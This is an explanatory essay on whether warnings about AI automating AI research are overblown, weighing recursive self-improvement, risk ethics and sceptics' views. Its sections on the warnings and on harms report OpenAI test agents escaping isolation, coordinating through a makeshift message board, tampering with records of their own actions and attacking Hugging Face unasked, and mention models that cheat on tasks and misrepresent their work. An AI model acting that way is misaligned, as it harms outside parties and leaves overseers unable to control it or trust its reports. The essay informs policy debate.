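# Are warnings about AI automating research overblown? How to weigh the experts, the sceptics and the public

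## What the warnings say and what would make them overblown

AI research and development (R&D) is the work of designing, building and testing AI systems. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. This change is called AI R&D automation. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier companies. Some of them explicitly aim to automate AI R&D. OpenAI, for example, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

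Many AI researchers and company leaders warn that automating AI research could speed up AI progress beyond human control. Others call the warnings exaggerated, premature or self-serving. Experts disagree among themselves, and polls in 2026 show that most of the public is worried too.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in the second week of September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the most capable people.) Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on how to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent (CBS News,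 *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that current models pose a "low" risk, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. So the 10 per cent figure is a forecast about where that process will lead.

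On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also warned, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of harm. Amodei proposed leaving enough time between advances for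 safety work and outside checks, but did not ask anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, publicly agreed, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

Some listeners suspected the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The three warnings differ a good deal, though, and any one of them could be overblown while the other two were sound. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", Hubinger gave a probability over ten years, and Amodei recommended a policy.

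### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. The cycle can run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as well as through a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls it a cycle because the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. A rise in the share of work done by AI does not by itself show that this is happening.

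Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to AI that does the whole job without people, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in 2026, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." Amodei's September essay says recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen" at Anthropic and elsewhere. The two statements can both be true, because Amodei was using the looser sense. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports progress toward recursive self-improvement, but says the company does not yet know how to reach "full" recursive self-improvement safely.

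The warnings are about how quickly the industry might move from recursive self-improvement in the loose sense to the full sense, and what would happen on the way. The loose kind is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out to the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Neither that nor the fact that the full kind has not happened shows that the warnings are overblown.

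An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, roughly as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. In a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Much of the present dispute is about whether an explosion is that certain. Recursive self-improvement can also be slow, or stop after a few cycles, without causing an explosion.

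### Five claims

The warnings bundle together several claims that call for different evidence:

1. AI does a large part of AI research work.
2. This speeds up AI progress.
3. The speed-up feeds on itself.
4. Human oversight falls behind.
5. The result could be catastrophic.

Whether claim 1 holds depends on what one counts. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort its research work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its researchers hand over more of every phase to AI agents than they did in January 2026, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. A company's report that AI writes most of its code can be true even if people still make most of its decisions.

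Claim 2 also does not follow automatically from claim 1. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and reports that human review of the new code has become a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process. To see how much a bottleneck matters, suppose AI does four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, while the remaining fifth goes at the old speed. The whole job then goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

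The argument becomes ambitious at claim 3. Suppose AI's help cuts the time a company needs for each new generation of models from a year to six months. If the interval stays at six months, ten generations take five years, which is a large speed-up but not one that causes further speed-ups. If each generation instead helps enough to cut the next interval by a quarter, ten generations take less than two years, and the last takes about two weeks. The interval could also lengthen again, if each advance is harder to find than the one before and AI's help doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold between these cases, with progress amplifying itself only when a small gain in AI's research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. We could observe a speed-up for some time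 without knowing which side of that threshold we are on.

Claim 4 concerns the people who are supposed to understand, test and correct the systems. A self-feeding speed-up would make their work harder, but oversight could fall behind without one. For example, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its present models write out before they answer, but Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". On the other hand, an automated AI researcher could work on safety, so oversight might speed up too. Someone can therefore accept claim 3 and reject claim 4, or the reverse.

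Claim 5 covers outcomes of very different sizes. The crippled internet that Amodei warns of and the human extinction that Hubinger warns of would both be catastrophes, but evidence that makes the first plausible may do little to support the second. Good treated control and speed as separate questions. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Good's line that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

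It is quite possible to accept the first two claims and stop there. Take an engineer at a frontier company who has not written a line of code for months, because AI agents write all of it, and whose team finishes projects in a third of the time. This engineer has no doubts about claims 1 and 2. But the engineer also sees colleagues struggling to review what the agents produce, and sees that people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. From this the engineer concludes that the gain will level off at about threefold, that people will stay in charge of the decisions that matter, and that no catastrophe will come by this route. The conclusion may be wrong, but there is nothing inconsistent in it. Anthropic describes a rather similar future, in which AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and considers it the likely next stage. (The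 company does not regard that future as safe. It mentions mass surveillance as one possible use of such systems.)

### Two ways of being overblown

A warning can be overblown because it sets a probability too high. This is the charge against Hubinger if the true chance of extinction within a decade is, say, one in a thousand. To make the charge stick, a critic needs reasons for a lower number, and the five claims help to locate them. Someone who gives claim 1 a probability of 63 per cent, and gives each later claim 63 per cent on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, ends up with about 10 per cent for all five together. Someone who puts 40 per cent at every step ends up with 1 per cent. Neither person is certain of anything, and their disagreement at each step is fairly modest, yet one of them sounds like Hubinger and the other sounds like a sceptic. (These figures cover only disasters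 that come through all five steps. AI could also do great harm in other ways, for instance in the hands of terrorists.)

A warning can also be overblown if it judges the probability correctly but urges too drastic a response. The dispute is then about what harm the response would do and whether it would work. A critic could accept Hubinger's 10 per cent and still oppose a slowdown, on the grounds that it would delay cures for diseases or let authoritarian states take the lead. Amodei takes both concerns seriously. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought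 this absurdly little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026) compares it to easing off the accelerator while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Both writers think the danger is grave, but they disagree about what to do. Even someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is ten times too high may find a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies enough to justify drastic measures.

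The two senses are hard to separate in practice because the probability depends partly on the response. Amodei holds that the choices of companies and governments change the odds of AI causing harm. If so, an estimate such as "10 per cent" is incomplete unless it states which precautions it assumes. It also follows that a warning which led to effective precautions would probably look overblown afterwards, even if it had been correct when made.

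A warning can be unproven without being overblown in either sense. Nobody has shown that AI progress will feed on itself to the point of an intelligence explosion, and the people who warn of one mostly say so. Reports of their warnings tend to understate this uncertainty. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported Chan and colleagues as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, when they had written only that automation could trigger one. The same article later reports that they called it far from certain. Lack of proof is a good objection to the claim that an explosion will happen, but a poor one to the claim that the chance of catastrophe is "more than 10 per cent", since a person who gives that figure may well expect the catastrophe not to happen.

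Most of the questions that divide the two camps bear on only some of the five claims. What AI systems can do in research today bears on claim 1 and, with more difficulty, on claim 2. Claim 3 is about whether automated research would keep speeding itself up, and the answer also limits how large the gain in claim 2 can become. Past technologies and past alarms are most useful for judging claims 3 to 5, where there is little direct evidence. Forecasters' track records bear mainly on claims 1 and 2, which events have already begun to test, and only indirectly on the rest. Surveys show how many people believe claim 5, which is some evidence about whether it is true if the people asked are in a position to know. Most people have to rely on someone else's judgement about claims 4 and 5, so the expertise and motives of the person giving the warning matter most for those claims.

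## The case for taking the warnings seriously

The fullest statement of the case is the paper by Chan and colleagues, published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern machine learning, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Those three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their employers to anything. Its argument is roughly this:

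- AI systems will do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.
- If they do, AI progress could accelerate radically.
- Such an acceleration would bring extreme risks as well as great benefits.
- Once it began, governments would have too little time to prepare.

Governments should therefore prepare now, before anyone knows whether the acceleration will happen.

### Why AI research may come first

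Chan and colleagues think AI research may be one of the first jobs that AI takes over. Almost all of it happens on computers, so an AI system doesn't need hands or a laboratory. Much of it has clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs faster than before. AI companies also know this job better than any other, because their own staff do it and leave detailed records of how. Finally, automating AI research would give a company a large lead over its competitors.

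The last of these reasons explains why companies are trying, but not why they would succeed. The point about measures of success applies to only part of the work, since nobody can quickly score a choice of research problem. The authors also admit that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. The expectation that automation will come soon therefore rests largely on a trend. The length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate they would complete projects that take several months by mid-2028. The authors call this extrapolation tentative.

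### From automated research to an explosion

A company with one AI system that does expert research can run many copies of it. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an error of up to a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ a few thousand. The automated researchers would then build better and cheaper successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. A company can use improved software in its research almost at once, whereas better chips take time to manufacture.

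The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It also counts workers rather than results, and 20 million researchers who share the same computers for their experiments will spend much of their time waiting. The authors list this as one source of friction, along with diminishing returns, scarce data, tasks that resist automation and training runs that last for months. They argue that a large speed-up is plausible because progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That comparison is weaker than it seems, since losing nine-tenths of a team can be crippling even where adding ten more teams would help only a little. They conclude only that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion and that the evidence, which is preliminary and mixed, does not rule it out.

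### Three harms

An explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, but it would also bring forward dangers. Chan and colleagues mainly fear that society could not adapt in time. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one by one. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI, so defence might not lag as far behind.

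Human oversight could also weaken. As people drop out of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and, in time, the expertise to fix them. An AI system with unintended aims could then "poison" its successors by building the same aims into them. The paper cites the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, which overseers depend on. Olson adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known harm.

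The third harm is that AI could erode checks on power. Courts, rival parties and rival states can restrain a government or a company only while it cannot vastly out-think them. An intelligence explosion could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might strike first. Within a country, a ruler who can automate the work of officials needs the consent of fewer people. This harm does not depend on AI escaping control, and AI that obeyed its owners perfectly might make it worse. Someone who rejects claim 4, that oversight falls behind, therefore still has a reason to worry about claim 5.

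The authors concede that none of this is certain. AI might surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society time to respond. Even a superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, materials and permits. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up soon enough to preserve the balance of power. The authors do not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and say only that the possibility is "significant enough to warrant urgent attention".

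### What the authors want governments to do

Much of what Chan and colleagues propose would test whether they are right. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Governments might also place auditors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. A sceptic could welcome these measures, because the figures would show whether the frictions are holding progress back.

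Other proposals would restrain companies directly. In their summary of the paper, Chan and colleagues suggest a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities, safety requirements for continued development, and the means to shut down dangerous experiments. Research systems could also run on networks with no connection to the internet. The remaining proposals are emergency plans for a loss of control or mass unemployment, and safeguards to keep governments' own AI within the law. Chan and colleagues' main reason for acting before the evidence is complete is that such safeguards can take years to set up, while an explosion might take months.

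### The argument from stakes

So far the argument shows at most that a catastrophe is possible. Treating that possibility as a reason to act requires a principle about risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting an hour. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In both cases, the heavier burden of proof falls on the side whose error would be worse. Price concludes that in a dispute about human extinction, this burden falls on those who want to set the danger aside.

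Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but its engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a far stricter limit of about 1 in 10 million, borrowed from commercial aviation.

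It is doubtful that any argument about a new technology could show its risk to be that low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

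If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the best journals. They also describe a particle collider at Brookhaven that ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in the argument for its safety.

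The same reasoning applies to reassurance about AI. An economist might argue that diminishing returns will prevent an intelligence explosion, and conclude that the chance of a catastrophe by this route is one in a million. A listener who is 90 per cent sure of the argument, and who sees a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it fails, should put the total chance at about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the economist is wrong.

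The formula undermines confidence that the risk is negligible, but it does not justify an estimate as high as Hubinger's 10 per cent. Allowing for a small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10 per cent, and it should lower an extremely high one. Someone who is 99.9 per cent certain of doom has overlooked the possibility of error, as has someone who is 99.9999 per cent certain of safety. The formula also requires a value for the chance of catastrophe if the reassuring argument fails, which nobody knows.

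### A break-even example

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). Dividing a measure's cost per person by $10 million also gives the smallest reduction in each person's risk of death that would justify its cost.

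The costs of the two measures below are chosen only for illustration. Mandatory reporting would cost the United States $1 billion a year for ten years, or about $30 per person, and would break even if it lowered the risk by three in a million. A pause in AI development would cost a tenth of one year's output, or $8,500 per person, and would have to lower the risk by 850 in a million to break even. The table shows what share of the risk each measure would have to remove if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

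| Chance of catastrophe without the measure | Share reporting must remove | Share a pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 3% | more than all of it |

Reporting looks worthwhile to almost anyone who thinks the danger is more than negligible, although a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. The pause is a much closer call. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could favour it if it would remove a tenth of the danger, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would need it to remove nearly all of the danger. A pause that only postponed the danger would remove none of it, so it would fail the test on every row.

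How well a measure works matters as much as the size of the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 per cent and widely varying assumptions about how far spending could reduce them. On average, the best policy was to spend about 8 per cent of output each year. In a third of the simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

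Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this kind of calculation to a list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The whole list would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. If it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth at least $646 billion to Americans, even with a low value placed on each life and a steep discount on later benefits. This result depends on the 0.1-point figure, which is their own judgement.

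The value of a life is also open to dispute. Judge Richard Posner, writing about the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, used $50,000 per life, based on what people pay to avoid very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that this figure rests on layers of assumption and that $35,000 would be just as defensible. To be worth their cost at Posner's value, reporting would have to lower the risk by 0.06 percentage points and the pause by 17. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could still support reporting if it removed a sixteenth of the danger, but even Hubinger's estimate would not justify the pause. Calculations like these can separate a cheap measure from an expensive one but cannot settle a close case.

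### Would tiny probabilities justify anything?

If a large enough loss can make up for a small probability, a person with a sufficiently frightening story could demand anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer's expected value is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and, instead of promising magic, appeals to the minute but real chance that an everyday act will alter the whole future of humanity.

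Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are more like one in ten than one in 10 quadrillion. Hubinger's figure also differs from the mugger's promise, though a critic may say it has no better support. People can examine the steps from automated research to catastrophe, and companies are already measuring the first of them.

It also helps to keep the stakes finite, because Pascal's mugger wins by always being able to promise more. Shulman and Thornley leave the value of future generations out of their calculation, partly because giving it overwhelming weight would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. Counting only the living limits how much any reduction in risk can be worth. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent per person, which would not pay for even the $30 reporting scheme.

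Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their formula might forbid something as harmless as dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it safe. They answer that with no plausible mechanism on either side, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Supporters of a pause need more than a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. They also have to show that a pause would make catastrophe less likely and would not, for example, hand the work to less careful developers.

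### False alarms

Warnings of a 10 per cent chance of disaster will come to nothing nine times out of ten, even if the figure is right. Each time, some people will conclude that the warners were foolish, and they may ignore the next warning, which could be the one that comes before a disaster. The break-even sums above leave out this harm.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, who were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large dangers because they expected to be blamed for alarmism and wasted money if nothing happened. In one of the studies, 500 AI researchers were asked about hypothetical warnings and worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely, severe risk from AI than a likely, moderate one. This suggests that fear of raising a false alarm stops people from giving some justified warnings. It does not show that the warnings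 they do give are justified, and a researcher's worry about embarrassment may have little influence compared with a company's interest in sounding powerful.

The essay *how much should the ideal person* recommends keeping score of warnings instead of denouncing each one that doesn't come true. If someone issues ten unrelated warnings at 10 per cent each, there is about a one-in-three chance that none comes true, so ten false alarms are only weak evidence against the person. Fifty in a row would happen only about once in 200 times if the figures were right, so that would be good evidence that they were too high. Nobody can score warnings of human extinction this way, but forecasts of the earlier steps, such as how much research AI will do next year, can soon be checked.

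The damage to credibility also depends on what the people giving the warning asked for. If companies file reports for ten years and the reports show nothing alarming, few people will feel deceived. People would find it much harder to forgive a long pause that later looked needless.

### The costs of delay

Slowing AI down could mean slower growth and later cures. Economists disagree about how much danger those benefits would justify, and the answer depends on whether AI only raises incomes or also lengthens lives. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if transformative AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, a society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent. Extra income is worth less and less to people who are already rich, and extinction would leave no one to benefit from it. In earlier work, however,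 Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life.

Suppose the pause in the example above also delayed medical advances that would have saved one American in a thousand. To be worthwhile, it would then have to lower the risk by 0.185 percentage points, more than twice as much as before. If the risk were 1 per cent, the pause would have to remove almost a fifth of it, and at 0.1 per cent even removing all of it would not be enough. This objection hardly applies to mandatory reporting, which delays little.

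Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that the long-term danger was real, but argued that researchers and officials with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. In July 2025 it found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at an ordinary technician's level, and inferred that there was plenty of time. That premise no longer holds, but the question of priorities remains. Price doubts that long-term dangers and urgent harms compete for attention as much as critics suppose, since responsible regulation of AI has to deal with both.

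The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because the case for the warnings makes it stronger. If an intelligence explosion can turn a small lead into a decisive one, falling behind would be very dangerous, and pausing alone would be a large gamble. Chan and colleagues therefore want international agreements that would let countries slow down "without fear of falling behind", and want the tools for checking compliance to be ready in advance. Until such tools exist, the objection counts heavily against a pause by one country. Chan and colleagues also warn of abuse at home, where a badly designed law could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours, eroding the checks on power that they want to protect.

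## The case that the warnings are exaggerated

Few critics of the warnings reject all five claims. Some expect AI to surpass people at most tasks but don't expect a catastrophe. Others have no settled view of the technology but distrust the companies that sell it. Their objections rest on different grounds, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it, and that it will transform society over decades, as earlier tools of that importance did. They object to treating it as something like a separate species. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal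 technologies too.

Their argument is about the gap between what an AI system can do and what happens as a result. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Individuals learn to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps, and much later organisations, laws and working habits adapt. (Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give these examples.) A better model speeds up only the first step. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

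In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, partly to rebut the common belief that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but often for chores such as typing up dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, so they are better evidence of how slowly adoption began than of how fast it is now.

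Narayanan and Kapoor can accept claims 1 and 2, that AI does much of AI research and speeds up progress, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. But they deny that claim 3 would have the consequences the warnings predict. In their view, the obstacles to building and deploying very powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. They also reject claim 4, that oversight falls behind. They argue that people can limit what a system is able to do even if nobody has managed to give it the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That now looks too confident, because OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart before the July attack on Hugging Face, though better security might have done so.

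Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Hubinger's estimate leaves up to a 90 per cent chance that AI will not kill everyone within a decade, so Hubinger could agree with them about the median. To show that the 10 per cent is too high, they would have to show that bad outcomes are rare, not just less likely than good ones. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. That is a fair criticism of Hubinger's figure, but governments still have to choose a policy, and one that rejects a pause is acting as if the danger were below some level, whether or not it names that level.

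Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to test against news about AI models. They told readers that a disappointing model should not persuade them of it and that a breakthrough should not put them off it. They did make some testable predictions. They said that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025, and that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

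Their position on self-improvement has shifted slightly. In 2025 they said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan first argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He then gave reasons not to worry about that prospect. But if recursive self-improvement is an exception to the framework, sceptics cannot use the framework to show that warnings about recursive self-improvement are overblown. They need a separate argument that the exception will not occur.

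### Better AI without a transformed world

AI models have improved enormously since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, but daily life has changed much less. In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania distinguished the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world, which people tend to confuse. He wrote that those who made the first prediction "have clearly been correct", as AI has done one thing after another that somebody had said it never would. He finds the lack of disruption all the more puzzling as a result, and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

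Economic data support this. American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Yet in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because companies import most of the equipment. Adding the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6 per cent. Both figures measure the effect of extra spending, and would be much the same if the data centres stood idle. Furman's simulation leaves out what people produce with AI's help. He sees a small gain in productivity beginning, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

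Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they suspect that the recent rise in American productivity growth has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* goes further, finding that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle.

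Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, puts American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and thinks AI is partly responsible. He argues that companies adopting a major technology first spend years reorganising and retraining, which lowers their measured productivity, and only later see the gains. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, the data are noisy, and Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that helps businesses adopt AI. If he is right about the delay, we would expect small gains at this stage whether AI turns out to be moderately useful or revolutionary.

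Hanania's distinction counts heavily against anyone who predicted that AI would have remade the economy by now, but less against the warnings of September 2026. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 and someone who expects none would both have predicted fairly ordinary growth in 2026, so that growth is weak evidence about which of them is right. It would be stronger evidence against the warnings if growth were still ordinary several years after AI had taken over most AI research.

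### Research inside the companies does not wait

A frontier company can use a new model in its own research without persuading a hospital board or a school district to buy it. It makes both the model and the tools around it, and its engineers can start using them the same day. Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied short pieces of code from chatbots over the next two years, and since 2025 have had agents that write and edit entire files.

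None of this requires the rest of the economy to change, and little of it would appear in national statistics. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that each leading company's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. He expected this to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore no argument against claims 1 and 2, and only a weak one against claim 3. Sceptics can still point to obstacles inside the companies, such as human code review, which already slows Anthropic down.

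Narayanan and Kapoor could also point to their view that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy a system and not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and no customer had adopted them. Companies also use their models internally, on valuable computers and with access to their own code, long before the public sees them. One could define "deployment" to include all of this, but then deployment would no longer be slow.

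Slow adoption by most people also offers little protection against a few dangerous users. Doctors adopt AI cautiously because of malpractice suits, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers has none of these reasons to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that new capabilities now reach users instantly, whereas people once had to wait years for a cheap computer and a decent internet connection.

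The deeper disagreement is about whether society's slowness protects people or endangers them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it gives people time to notice problems and many chances to correct them. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research at the non-profit Forethought, sees it as a danger in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Like Chan and colleagues, he fears that capabilities could advance faster than laws and safety tests. Both sides can therefore accept the same evidence of slow adoption. That evidence is reassuring about harms that depend on ordinary customers using AI, such as mass unemployment, but much less so about an AI escaping control, a cyberattack or a company using its own models to gain power.

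### The warnings as self-interest

Other critics focus more on the people who issue the warnings than on the technology. They suspect that talk of dangerous AI benefits AI companies, either by advertising how powerful their products are or by inviting rules that protect them from competition. Their objection is that a company's warnings are no reason to believe the five claims, which could still be true.

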